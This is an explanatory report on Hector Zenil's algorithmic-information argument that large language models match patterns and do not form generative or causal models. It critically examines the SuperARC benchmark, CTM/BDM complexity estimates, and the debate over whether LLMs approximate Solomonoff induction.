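# Hector Zenil's argument that large language models match patterns and do not build causal models

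## What Zenil means by compression, abstraction and a causal model

Hector Zenil researches algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. He works at King's College London, and his papers also list an affiliation with the company Oxford Immune Algorithmics. He argues that the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT match patterns in their training data and do not build models of whatever produced that data. His argument depends on an unusually strict idea of what a model is, which is several decades older than ChatGPT.

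A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is one bit if the network gave the right token a probability of 1/2 and three bits if it gave 1/8. Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026) explains that multiplying the successive probabilities gives a probability for the whole text. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions or to reason, but Zenil's argument is mainly about next-token prediction.

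The penalty in bits is also a file size, because a suitable coder can store a text in few bits if the model gives it a high probability. Training an LLM is therefore a form of compression, but Zenil argues that it is the wrong form.

### Short programs and what they imply

The file compressor gzip replaces repeated stretches of data with short references and gives the most common symbols the shortest codes. This is statistical compression, which is what Zenil means by pattern matching. The first million binary digits of pi repeat no more than coin tosses would, so gzip returns a file of about the same size. (If the file stores each digit as a text character, gzip does shrink it, but only by rewriting the characters as bits.) Yet a program of a few hundred characters can print all million digits. Printing a billion makes the program only about ten bits longer, because it has to specify a larger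 number of digits. Zenil and Adams (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Cellular Automata*, make the same point with the sequence 1234567…, which the dictionary-based compressor LZW fails to shorten although the rule "start at 1 and keep adding 1" generates it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s on a fixed universal machine (one that can run any program). K(s) is small for the first million digits of pi, but it is almost always close to a million bits for a million coin tosses, because usually no program is much shorter than one that lists every toss. No algorithm can compute K for every object.

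Algorithmic probability starts from the same machine but counts every program and not just the shortest. Feed the machine coin flips as its program, and the chance that it stops with s as its output is

m(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output s,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program adds about one thousandth to the sum and a 20-bit program about one millionth. The definition allows no valid program to be the beginning of another, which keeps the total over all objects at or below one. Leonid Levin's coding theorem then ties the two quantities together: −log₂ m(s) equals K(s) up to a constant. Objects with short programs are the ones that random programming produces often.

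Ray Solomonoff turned this into a theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction keeps every program consistent with the data so far, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and averages their predictions. For example, the formulas 2n and 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) both fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but the first gives 10 next and the second gives 34. If the first takes 20 bits to write as a program and the second takes 50, the first gets about a billion times the weight.

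Zenil uses the same four numbers to show what a program adds to the data. The program "print even numbers" implies 10, 12 and every later even number, although none of them has appeared. A generative mechanism is a program, equation or causal model that, like this one, produces the observations and implies others not yet seen. A method that only counts frequencies gives the unseen numbers no weight. This is true of a table of counts but less clearly true of a neural network, which does assign probability to sequences absent from its training data.

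In *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Nautilus, Zenil described abstraction as compressing an observation into its most important features, and called compression "basically the history of science". Astronomers, for example, compressed long records of the planets' past positions into models. On this view, predicting means running the compressed model forward.

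### Estimating what nobody can compute

Since K is uncomputable, any practical use of the theory needs an approximation, and most researchers have used ordinary file compressors. Zenil's alternative is the Coding Theorem Method (CTM), which applies Levin's theorem in reverse: if many programs output a string, the string must be simple. The procedure is to

1. take every Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer) of some small size;
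2. run each one up to a time limit and record what it outputs;
3. divide the number of machines that output a given string by the number of machines in the class;
4. take the negative logarithm of that fraction as the string's complexity.

Suppose the class has 2²⁰ machines, about a million. If 2¹⁴ of them output a string, that string scores 6 bits, and if only 2⁴ do, it scores 16 bits. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Zenil tried the approach on very small machines in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007). The main computation came in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), which approximated the output frequencies of all machines with five states and two symbols. In the usual convention, each of the ten combinations of state and symbol has 22 possible instructions, so the class contains 22¹⁰ machines,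 or about 27 trillion. Even so, it yields usable estimates only for strings of up to about 12 bits.

The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends the estimates to larger objects. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, cut the object into blocks small enough for CTM and combine the results:

BDM = Σ (CTM(b) + log₂ n), summed over the distinct blocks b,

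where n is the number of times block b occurs. If a 96-bit string consists of one 12-bit block repeated eight times, its BDM is the CTM value of that block plus three bits. Eight different blocks would cost eight separate CTM values.

Zenil's 2026 paper lists several limits of these methods, including their dependence on the choice of reference machine. Switching universal machines provably changes K by no more than a constant, but for a 12-bit string that constant can be larger than K itself. Delahaye and Zenil partly addressed this in 2007 with experiments in which small Turing machines and cellular automata (simple grid programs) produced similar frequency distributions for four-bit strings. The result is encouraging, though both systems are very simple and four bits is very short.

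How the data is cut into blocks also affects the estimate. According to *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024), BDM approaches Kolmogorov complexity at best and block entropy, a purely statistical quantity, at worst. Pi is a bad case because the BDM formula depends only on which blocks occur and how often, and 12-bit blocks of pi are as varied as blocks of coin tosses. BDM with blocks of that size will therefore rate a million digits of pi as close to random, much as gzip does. Larger blocks would help, as Zenil and Adams point out, but CTM cannot estimate their complexity. The theory thus distinguishes sharply between statistical compression and the search for programs, but BDM makes that distinction only within small blocks of data.

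### Causes as programs

Zenil also gives "causal" an algorithmic meaning. *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems* (2017), which he wrote with several colleagues, defines an object as random, "and thus non-causal", if its complexity is about equal to its length. An object has a causal explanation if a program shorter than the object generates it.

Zenil's group looks for such a program using a method called algorithmic information dynamics. They change or remove part of an object and measure the difference in its estimated complexity, BDM(after) − BDM(before). They reason that a process running undisturbed under one rule has nearly constant complexity, because the rule, the starting point and the number t are enough to describe its state at step t. A larger change suggests that something outside the process has interfered.

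Zenil and Adams tried this on elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They chose six rules, ran each for 80 steps from random rows of 100 cells, then flipped one cell in the starting row and ran the rule again. Averaged over 1,000 starting rows, BDM was more sensitive to the flips than LZW file size was. The experiment does not show that the method can discover a rule, because they already knew the rules and a difference in BDM does not by itself identify one.

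It also matters whether a perturbation changes a system or only a record of it. Flipping a cell and rerunning the automaton is an intervention on a simulated system. Deleting a value from a finished data set and re-estimating the data set's complexity measures how much that value contributes to the description, but it doesn't show how the system that produced the data would respond to a change.

A textbook by Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér (2023) gives a simple example of the stronger kind in the chapter *A Computational Approach to Causality*. Series X is a sine wave and series Z is a moving average of X, so the two are correlated. Changing a point in X alters Z, but changing a point in Z leaves X as it was, which suggests that X influences Z. Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér then want to recover the functions "sine" and "moving average", because these can produce any number of future values.

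#### The dispute with Pearl

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework dominates the study of causal inference, represents causes as a graph with variables as nodes and direct influences as arrows. He distinguishes observing a variable from intervening to set it. If you see that a barometer has fallen, a storm is likely. But if somebody forces the needle down, which Pearl writes as do(barometer falls), the chance of a storm is no higher than usual, because the intervention removes the arrow from air pressure to barometer. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for using the graph to convert expressions containing do() into expressions about observed probabilities.

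Zenil's 2026 paper cites another of his papers, *Do-Calculus as an Incomplete Theory of Causation*. Zenil and Adams had already criticized Pearl's calculus in 2021, arguing that it assumes a causal graph and offers no way to arrive at one. They also argued that because its answers are probabilities, anyone who applies it must fall back on correlation and regression to compare the system before and after the intervention. Algorithmic information dynamics would instead use algorithmic probability and return a ranked set of candidate programs. For the barometer, Zenil and Adams offer the intuition, without calculating anything, that few short programs lead from the falling needle to the storm and more lead from the storm to the needle.

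Zenil calls Pearl's calculus "incomplete" in the sense that it does not generate mechanisms. This is an objection to its scope and differs from the usual technical sense of the word. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that whenever observational data and the graph determine a causal effect, some sequence of Pearl's rules will derive it. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) disputes completeness for a more general version of that problem. Huang and Valtorta's theorem neither refutes nor supports Zenil's objection.

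The do-calculus does assume a graph, but the wider research tradition around it has long inferred graphs from statistical dependences. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) even infer them using algorithmic information. They replace statistical independence with the absence of shared algorithmic information, so that a causal graph can explain similarities between single objects without repeated samples. Programs and graphs are therefore not necessarily competing approaches. The complaint about correlation is weaker, because in the barometer case the observed correlation is the same whether one asks about seeing or doing. The answers differ because of the arrow in the graph, which is not a statistical quantity.

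#### Short programs that are not causes

The most serious difficulty for Zenil's account, which Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér raise themselves, is that a short program need not be the true cause. Someone who sees only a napkin move cannot rule out that a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate chain of levers and pulleys, moved it. A black box that computes x + a − a gives the same output as one that returns x. Epicycles, the circles moving on circles in Earth-centred astronomy, predicted the planets' apparent motions about as well as Sun-centred models did.

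The chapter's answer is Occam's razor, which means preferring the simpler explanation and then testing it. This is a sensible way to order hypotheses, but in the first two examples the simplest hypothesis is false, and observing the output would never reveal this. "Simplest" also depends on the reference machine. Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, therefore treat algorithmic causality as distinct from causal structure that is identifiable in Pearl's sense. By 2026 Zenil was calling simplicity "a prior, not a guarantee of truth" and asking for independent evidence as well.

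### The argument against language models

For Zenil's views between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024, this report has only one dated text, the 2023 textbook he wrote with Kiani and Tegnér. The relevant passage is about machine learning in general, not ChatGPT. Essays and social-media posts from those years may add to it. Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér wrote that statistical machine learning "cannot find or generate mechanistic models from data", at least without a symbolic inference engine, though they granted that deep learning works "amazingly well" as a black box. They gave a good example from medicine. Several sets of molecules may predict a disease equally well because they rise and fall together, though none of those sets is the mechanism of the disease. They also claimed that such methods need retraining for even slightly different data. This fits the image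 classifiers of the 2010s better than LLMs, which by 2023 could take on many new tasks from instructions alone.

Put together with the definitions above, the argument against LLMs runs as follows:

1. Intelligence requires abstraction and prediction.
2. Abstraction and prediction require finding short programs that generate the data.
3. Next-token training finds statistical regularities only.
4. Therefore LLMs lack abstraction and prediction in the sense that intelligence requires.

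Premise 1 is partly a definition, and Zenil told Nautilus that the aim was to capture the kind of intelligence useful in science, not conversation. Epicycles are a possible counterexample to premise 2, because the mechanism was wrong and not especially short, yet it predicted well for centuries. The section "The SuperARC test and what it found" covers the benchmark that Zenil and colleagues built on these two premises, and compares the conclusion with how actual models behave.

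The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which infers what the trained network contains from what the training objective rewards. This inference may not hold, because a network might reach a low penalty on some data by implementing the program that generated the data. "Whether language models can form generative and causal models" tests this premise, including the claim that LLMs approximate Solomonoff induction.

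## The SuperARC test and what it found

SuperARC is a group of tests in which an AI model receives a sequence of digits and has to predict how it continues, or write a formula or program that generates it. Zenil conceived it to measure abstraction and prediction, the two abilities central to his argument. The name alludes to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

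Zenil's group posted the work as a preprint in March 2025. King's College London followed in April with a press release, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025). It reported that chatbots were far from general intelligence or superintelligence, that newer versions "occasionally" did worse than older ones, and that progress "may" require neurosymbolic models, which join neural networks to explicit programs or rules. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, with Zenil as senior author, published the final version, *SuperARC* (2026), in Nature Communications in June 2026. Its abstract makes stronger claims, stating that the latest chatbot versions "often regress" and that further progress "can only be achieved" in combination with symbolic approaches.

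Zenil also presented the test in a talk titled *Why LLMs Can't Escape the Pattern-Matching Prison if They Don't Learn Recursive Compression*. Recursive compression is his term for compressing data into a program that can regenerate it. The talk's title leaves open that an LLM might learn to do this, but the journal abstract does not.

### Predicting the next digit

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues gave the first task to Chronos, TimeGPT-1 and Lag-Llama, three forecasting models from 2023 and early 2024 that use the same kind of neural network as LLMs but train on series of numbers. Each model had to predict the last digit of binary sequences, some random and some of a kind the authors call "climbers".

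SuperARC identifies climbers by ranking strings by their estimated complexity, using CTM and BDM, the two methods described in the previous section. Longer strings usually rank as more complex, but a climber, such as 0101010101, ranks among much shorter strings because its structure makes it simple.

Lag-Llama predicted the last digit of climbers correctly 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. On random strings, all three did about as well as guessing, as any method should. Another task was to predict the last 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of various integer sequences. The forecasts got worse as the sequences became more complex, whether or not the scoring took the order of the numbers into account.

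CTM/BDM served as the "gold standard", and the abstract reports that this hybrid outperformed the specialized forecasting models. But the choice of climbers heavily favours CTM/BDM. A string counts as a climber because CTM/BDM already rates it as simple. Flipping its last digit will probably worsen that rating, so a predictor that picks the ending CTM/BDM rates as simpler will tend to be right. A fairer test would use sequences from rules chosen without consulting CTM/BDM.

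The authors call CTM/BDM neurosymbolic because it combines statistics with a search over programs, and they liken it to the networks inside LLMs. But it contains no neural network, so its success on climbers is not evidence that adding symbolic methods to an LLM would help.

### Writing formulas and programs

The second task was the first to include chat models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and others integer sequences at three levels of complexity. A person would easily spot the pattern in the simplest sequences. The middle group came from longer recursive formulas, and the most complex sequences looked random. The models could answer with any formula that reproduced the sequence. In another experiment, meant to test originality, they had to find several different formulas or Python scripts for the same sequence.

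The authors sorted the answers into four classes. For the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, these would be

- known sequence: "the first five primes";
- pure mathematics: a polynomial that passes through the five values;
- not found: no usable answer;
- print (scripts only): a script that contains the five numbers and prints them.

Accuracy fell steeply as the sequences became more complex. Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did relatively well, and the models from Meta and Mistral did worst. The models' formulas also grew longer and less compressible for more complex sequences, which Zenil and his colleagues interpret as an inability to find concise models. This is weak evidence, because even a perfect compressor needs longer programs for more complex sequences. A gap between the models' formulas and the shortest known ones would count against the models.

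The third task tested only ChatGPT, which wrote programs for such sequences in seven programming languages, including ArnoldC, a joke language made of Arnold Schwarzenegger's film lines. Most of the correct programs just printed the target sequence. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, made no difference. Programs in Mathematica copied less at the middle level than at the lowest, which the authors attribute to the language's ability to reproduce many well-studied sequences. They conclude that ChatGPT selects from cases it has seen before rather than working out the rule.

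The prompt complicates this conclusion. The authors asked for code "to produce the sequence", without explanations or comments, and did not ask for a short program or a general rule. A print statement fully answers that request, and many programmers would have written one. The authors kept the prompt minimal to avoid giving the models hints, but as a result a copied sequence can mean either that the model could not find the rule or that it did not look for one because the prompt did not require it.

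A separate benchmark, *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), largely removes this ambiguity because it gives code-writing models the explicit task of compressing a sequence by producing a short program that outputs it. Some of the models' programs were too simple and gave the wrong output, while others repeated the input in over-complicated ways. So models of early 2025 had trouble finding short programs even when told to.

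### The ranking of chat models

The main results come from a fourth test, SuperARC-seq. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues asked 28 chat models for formulas that reproduce 100 short binary sequences. They checked whether each formula worked and divided the correct ones into three types. A "print" answer copies the sequence. An "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the 1s, so that 00100100 becomes "ones at positions 3 and 6". Anything else counts as a real formula. The score is

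φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of all answers that are real formulas, ordinal answers and prints. Each δ measures how well the answers of that type compress their sequences. For a single answer,

δ = tanh(nBDM(sequence) / nBDM(formula)).

Here nBDM is BDM rescaled to account for an object's size, and tanh maps any positive number into the range from 0 to 1. The next step is to take the harmonic mean over all answers of the type. If a formula is exactly as complex as its sequence, the ratio is 1 and δ is 0.762, so compression gives a δ above 0.762.

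Of Claude 3.5's answers, for example, 6% were real formulas with δ₁ = 0.449, 14% were ordinal with δ₂ = 0.428, and the other 80% were wrong. Its score is therefore 0.06 × 0.449 + 0.14 × 0.428/10, or about 0.033.

| Model | Released | Real formula | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
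| Claude 3.7 | Feb 2025 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | Jun 2024 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 0% | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.012 |
| GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.004 |
| Grok-3 | Feb 2025 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
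| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 models got every answer wrong and scored zero, including Claude 4.5, Grok 4.1 and the last three in the table. Several of these models came out after the paper's submission in June 2025, so they must have been added during peer review. The newest are now about a year old.

A row labelled "AIXI/BDM/CTM" tops the ranking with a perfect 1.000. AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent that no computer can run, and the authors write that CTM/BDM "would achieve" perfect scores "by design". The row is best read as a definition of the maximum score, not a measurement.

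The chat models' scores are real measurements, but they are hard to interpret. Only Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout produced any real formulas. Claude's δ of 0.449 means that its formulas were about twice as complex as the sequences, relative to size, so by the paper's own criterion they did not compress anything. The order of the leading models also depends on the weights given to each type of answer. If ordinal answers counted for a twentieth instead of a tenth, Claude 3.5 would lead with 0.030 and GPT-4.5 would fall to 0.021.

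The evidence that newer models regress is weaker than it looks. GPT-4.5 scored 0.042 and GPT-5 scored zero, but all of GPT-4.5's answers were ordinal, and the authors describe these as "soft copies" that involve no abstraction. GPT-5's lower score therefore doesn't show a loss of abstraction. The decline is also not uniform, since GPT-4o scored zero and the later GPT-4.5 ranked first. The authors name Grok as the one exception to the decline, but in their table Grok-3 scores 0.001 and Grok-4 scores zero.

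The zeros are odd. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reproduced all 100 sequences by copying them. GPT-5.2 could surely have done the same, so its zero does not measure its ability to reproduce a short string. Perhaps the newer models tried to find real formulas and failed every time, in which case the scoring penalized them for attempting what the test is meant to reward. The format of their answers may also have caused grading errors. Settling this would require reading the raw answers. The researchers have put their data and code in a public repository, where they also promise to keep the ranking up to date.

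These scores are for binary sequences only. When Zenil and his co-authors included 90 integer sequences, the models gave more real formulas and scored much higher. They think the models were recalling familiar sequences and their formulas from training, so they excluded the integers. That is plausible for the primes or the Fibonacci numbers, but rules may also be easier for the models to work out from integers than from strings of zeros and ones. Testing integer sequences generated by newly invented rules would have helped to separate the two explanations. Excluding the integers is also hard to reconcile with the authors' claim that the encoding does not matter as long as it stays fixed.

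The SuperARC paper reports that resampling the 100 sequences many times barely changed the binary scores. The results therefore do not depend on a few unusual sequences, but resampling doesn't test whether they would hold with a different prompt, different weights or another type of sequence.

### The theorem on prediction and compression

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also use martingales, which are mathematical models of betting strategies, to prove that prediction and compression are equivalent. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets on each digit of a 20-digit binary string at fair odds, so that a correct bet doubles the stake. A gambler who ends with £1,024, or £2¹⁰, has in effect given the string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, whereas coin tosses would give it 2⁻²⁰. The string therefore compresses to about 10 bits. The theorem also covers the reverse, that short descriptions lead to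 good predictions. Their version applies to compression by any kind of program, not just compression based on frequencies.

The theorem applies to all predictors, including LLMs. It does not show how well any particular LLM predicts, or whether the network has found a program or only a set of frequencies. The abstract uses the theorem to conclude that further progress requires symbolic approaches, but this conclusion also depends on the third premise of Zenil's argument, that LLMs learn only statistical regularities. The theorem does not support that premise.

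The SuperARC paper gives a separate reason for doubting LLMs. It accepts that an LLM with external memory can in theory carry out any computation, but says the tested models cannot because their context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) are limited. Strictly speaking, though, no physical computer has unlimited memory, and the table of small Turing machines behind CTM covers only a tiny part of the space of programs.

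They also argue that models have improved on human-centred benchmarks while getting worse on SuperARC, which "should be impossible" if both measured the same predictive ability. If the decline is genuine, the two kinds of test do measure different things, but this does not show that SuperARC measures the more fundamental one.

### From low scores to a lack of abstraction

The most obvious worry about the inference is that it relies heavily on CTM/BDM, which is used to select the climbers, measure compression in the score and define the ideal that the models fall short of. Zenil and his co-authors argue that the models fail mostly on short sequences, where BDM is most accurate; that the conclusions depend on broad patterns and not on fine differences in complexity; and that their baseline searches through actual programs and does not rely on BDM estimates.

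The first answer conflicts with an older criticism of CTM. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, argued that the method is least reliable for short strings. CTM depends on Levin's coding theorem, which holds only up to a constant. Vitányi put that constant at well over 100 bits for the standard proof, while the complexities that CTM estimates are probably below 20 bits. He wrote that the method is "only suggestive and can not be proved correct".

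In *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, Zenil (2020) replied that file compressors detect only statistical repetition, and that different methods suit different kinds of data. He also argued that some of the machines for which complexity estimates go badly wrong are artificial constructions. This is a reasonable case for using CTM as a practical tool, but it does not supply the missing proof. For SuperARC the second answer is more convincing, because checking whether a formula reproduces its sequence does not require CTM. The wrong answers would be wrong under any measure of complexity. Vitányi's objection applies more to the exact scores and the choice of climbers.

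The scoring also makes no allowance for cases where copying is the right answer. The binary sequences include random strings as well as climbers, and random strings usually have no shorter description. Even for a fairly regular string of 12 digits, a formula may well take more characters than the string itself. SuperARC-seq always gives answers that just print the sequence a hundredth of the weight of real formulas, so a model that correctly recognized a string as random and copied it would get almost no credit. The ideal row has real formulas for 100% of the sequences. Zenil told Nautilus that a superintelligent system would make predictions "where predictions are possible". A score that followed this definition would reward a model for recognizing when no shorter description is available.

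The ranking also has no human baseline. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on these tasks, though they argue that people could in principle solve them given enough time. If most people would also score close to zero, a model's low score shows that it is not superintelligent in Zenil's demanding sense, but not that it lacks the kind of abstraction people have.

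In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper about AI testing in general, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that no single number can capture it without arbitrary choices about what to count. They expect AI to combine superhuman performance in some areas with surprising errors in others, so failing at a seemingly obvious task does not by itself show a lack of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, success on one type of task does not establish it. Zenil and his colleagues partly agree, since they write in the SuperARC paper that a system could excel at their test and still lack common sense or social intelligence. They are less cautious when they treat low scores as evidence that the models cannot generalize.

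Results on other tests have since made that conclusion harder to defend. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues noted that the models' low scores on SuperARC resembled those on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. It also gives Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions and work out the goal and the rules. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between requests, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The organizers of ARC-AGI-3 warn that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, but working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment is close to what Zenil means by abstraction.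 If Astra still did badly on short binary strings, the cause would more likely be something specific to that task, such as the prompt or the encoding, than a general inability to abstract.

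## Whether language models can form generative and causal models

The third premise of Zenil's argument is that next-token training finds only statistical regularities. Several theorists hold nearly the opposite view, that a network which learns to predict text approximates Solomonoff induction, the ideal form of prediction that favours short programs.

### The dispute over Solomonoff induction

Wan and Mei (2025) give the boldest version in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They take a text that the LLM compresses to, say, 1,000 bits and put the compressed version into a program, along with the number of decoding steps and a random seed. On a machine that already contains the LLM, the program decompresses the text and then continues it.

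The text's surrogate weight is the sum, over all seeds, of 2 to the power of minus the program's length. It cannot exceed Solomonoff's weight, because Solomonoff's sum includes these programs and all others. Training shortens the compressed text, which raises the surrogate weight. If the compressed text shrinks from 1,000 bits to 900, the weight grows by a factor of roughly 2¹⁰⁰. Wan and Mei also show that the next-token probabilities implied by the surrogate match the LLM's, apart from a factor that is the same for every token.

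Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that a quantity can rise a long way towards a ceiling and still be far below it. They point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that the surrogate is already close to Solomonoff's weight. The argument depends mostly on that assumption. The same construction works for any predictor that can drive a coder, including one that only counts symbols, so every such predictor would count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, even where their predictions conflict. The construction also treats the LLM as part of the machine, so the billions of bits in its weights add nothing to the length of the program.

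Wan and Mei's experiment also doesn't settle whether language models form generative and causal models. Their theory suggested filling a prompt with the examples on which a model is least confident, and this worked better than using those on which it is most confident. The gain was large for a small Qwen model sorting spam (90% accuracy against 77%) and negligible for a larger Llama model (85.6% against 85.2%). But many theories of learning would also predict that hard examples teach more than easy ones.

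Zenil's reply concerns what the training objective rewards. If P is the distribution of the training text and Q is the model's distribution, the expected penalty per text is

H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where H(P) is the unavoidable uncertainty in the text and D(P‖Q) measures how far the model is from matching it. Training can only reduce D, which reaches zero when Q equals P. Neither term mentions programs or their lengths. Perfect training therefore reproduces whatever distribution the developers supplied, and any preference for short programs has to come from the data, the architecture or the training procedure.

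Training data can lead a network to favour outputs that short programs can generate, even with the ordinary training objective. Zenil and his co-authors cite Grau-Moya and colleagues, who in 2024 trained networks on sequences generated by universal Turing machines. Random programs are more likely to produce such outputs, so a network that matches this data well moves towards Solomonoff's predictions. Zenil and colleagues accept the general point and call their result "not a representational impossibility theorem for transformers", the type of network behind LLMs. They allow that a network might learn a bounded form of program search. Young and Witbrock's 2024 proposal to model transformers as bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction is compatible with this.

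The reply therefore claims only that the training objective does not guarantee a causal model, and it leaves open whether a particular network has learned one. This claim is weaker than the third premise, which now needs evidence from actual models.

### Measurements on 26 models

Zenil and colleagues tested how well 26 versions of LLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral series (0.8 to 35 billion parameters) predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They also listed 177,591 small programs that generate such sequences: constants, repeating patterns of up to five digits, and rules that compute each digit from the previous one or two. The simplest programs take 3.58 bits to describe and the most complex take 20.43, so a Solomonoff-style weighting gives the simplest about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex.

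Such a weighted mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that a component of weight w gives it, so it needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits than that component to encode the sequence. Zenil and his co-authors used the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) code as their baseline, which ignores complexity and predicts from running frequencies. After n digits, c of them 1s, it gives a probability of (c + ½)/(n + 3/2) that the next digit is 1. A mixture that includes the KT code with a weight of 0.10 needs at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, more bits than the KT code alone.

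None of the 26 models stayed within that bound. On each model's worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model trailed the KT code by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

These gaps are large. A predictor that always gave each digit a probability of 1/3 would never trail the KT code by more than about 32.4 bits over 24 digits. On its worst sequence, the median model trailed by more than that, so it must have given high probabilities to digits that did not come next. For the three models nearest the bound, the worst sequence was random digits, which follow no rule. Their shortfall is partly a tendency to predict patterns in noise, which is a different fault from missing a program.

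The figure of 3.32 bits also depends on the chosen weight of 0.10. In Solomonoff's own mixture, the length of the KT code's program would set its weight, and hardly any programming language could express that program in 3.32 bits. A true Solomonoff predictor might therefore miss this bound as well. A more informative test is whether the gap stops growing, as it must for any mixture that includes the KT code. Zenil and his co-authors extended the sequences to 256 digits for some models. The gap settled at about 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the bound but kept growing for three others. On this test, some LLMs behave like a mixture with a smaller weight on the KT code and others do not.

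The results depend heavily on how the digits are formatted in the prompt. The models saw bare digits with no instructions, and the researchers discarded any probability that a model gave to other tokens, which in one case was 83% of the total. They also computed a score that is 0 if a model's losses depend on program length as the mixture's do and 1 if they resemble the KT code's. In the Qwen3.5 series, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest, but most of this apparent improvement with scale disappeared when a space was added after each digit. The same change moved one Gemma model's score from 2.47 to −1.74.

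Zenil and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to these models, these programs and this way of presenting digits. Another reason for caution is that they read each model's probabilities for the next digit directly, so even the reasoning models had no chance to work anything out first.

In a separate experiment they compared explicit search with a small transformer. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a sequence from one of 48 hidden rules and had to predict the next 64. The transformer, trained from scratch on those 16 bits, got 54% right. The search averaged the predictions of every rule on its list that fitted the 16 bits, and got 75%. It had a large advantage, because its list of 11,250 rules included the right one. The results also fit poorly with Solomonoff's idea of giving shorter programs more weight, since weighting the same rules that way lowered the score to 65%.

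### Reasoning with causes

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Zenil's 2026 argument that addresses him by name. Vitányi's 2020 criticism concerns CTM, not language models. The best outside evidence comes from researchers who studied similar questions independently.

In 2023 Zečević, Willig and colleagues called LLMs "causal parrots", meaning that they repeat causal statements from their training text but can't reason causally. Later experiments have tested this on problems that a model can't answer just by recalling facts. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) used a collider, a causal graph in which two independent causes share one effect. In one of its stories, urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. If mobility is known to be high, learning that urbanization is also high should make low interest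 in religion less likely, because urbanization already explains the mobility. This is called explaining away. If nothing is known about mobility, learning about one cause should not change the estimate of the other.

People do poorly at both. The 48 students in the comparison group explained away only weakly, and they treated one cause as a sign of the other. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students, and Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did worse than the students at both.

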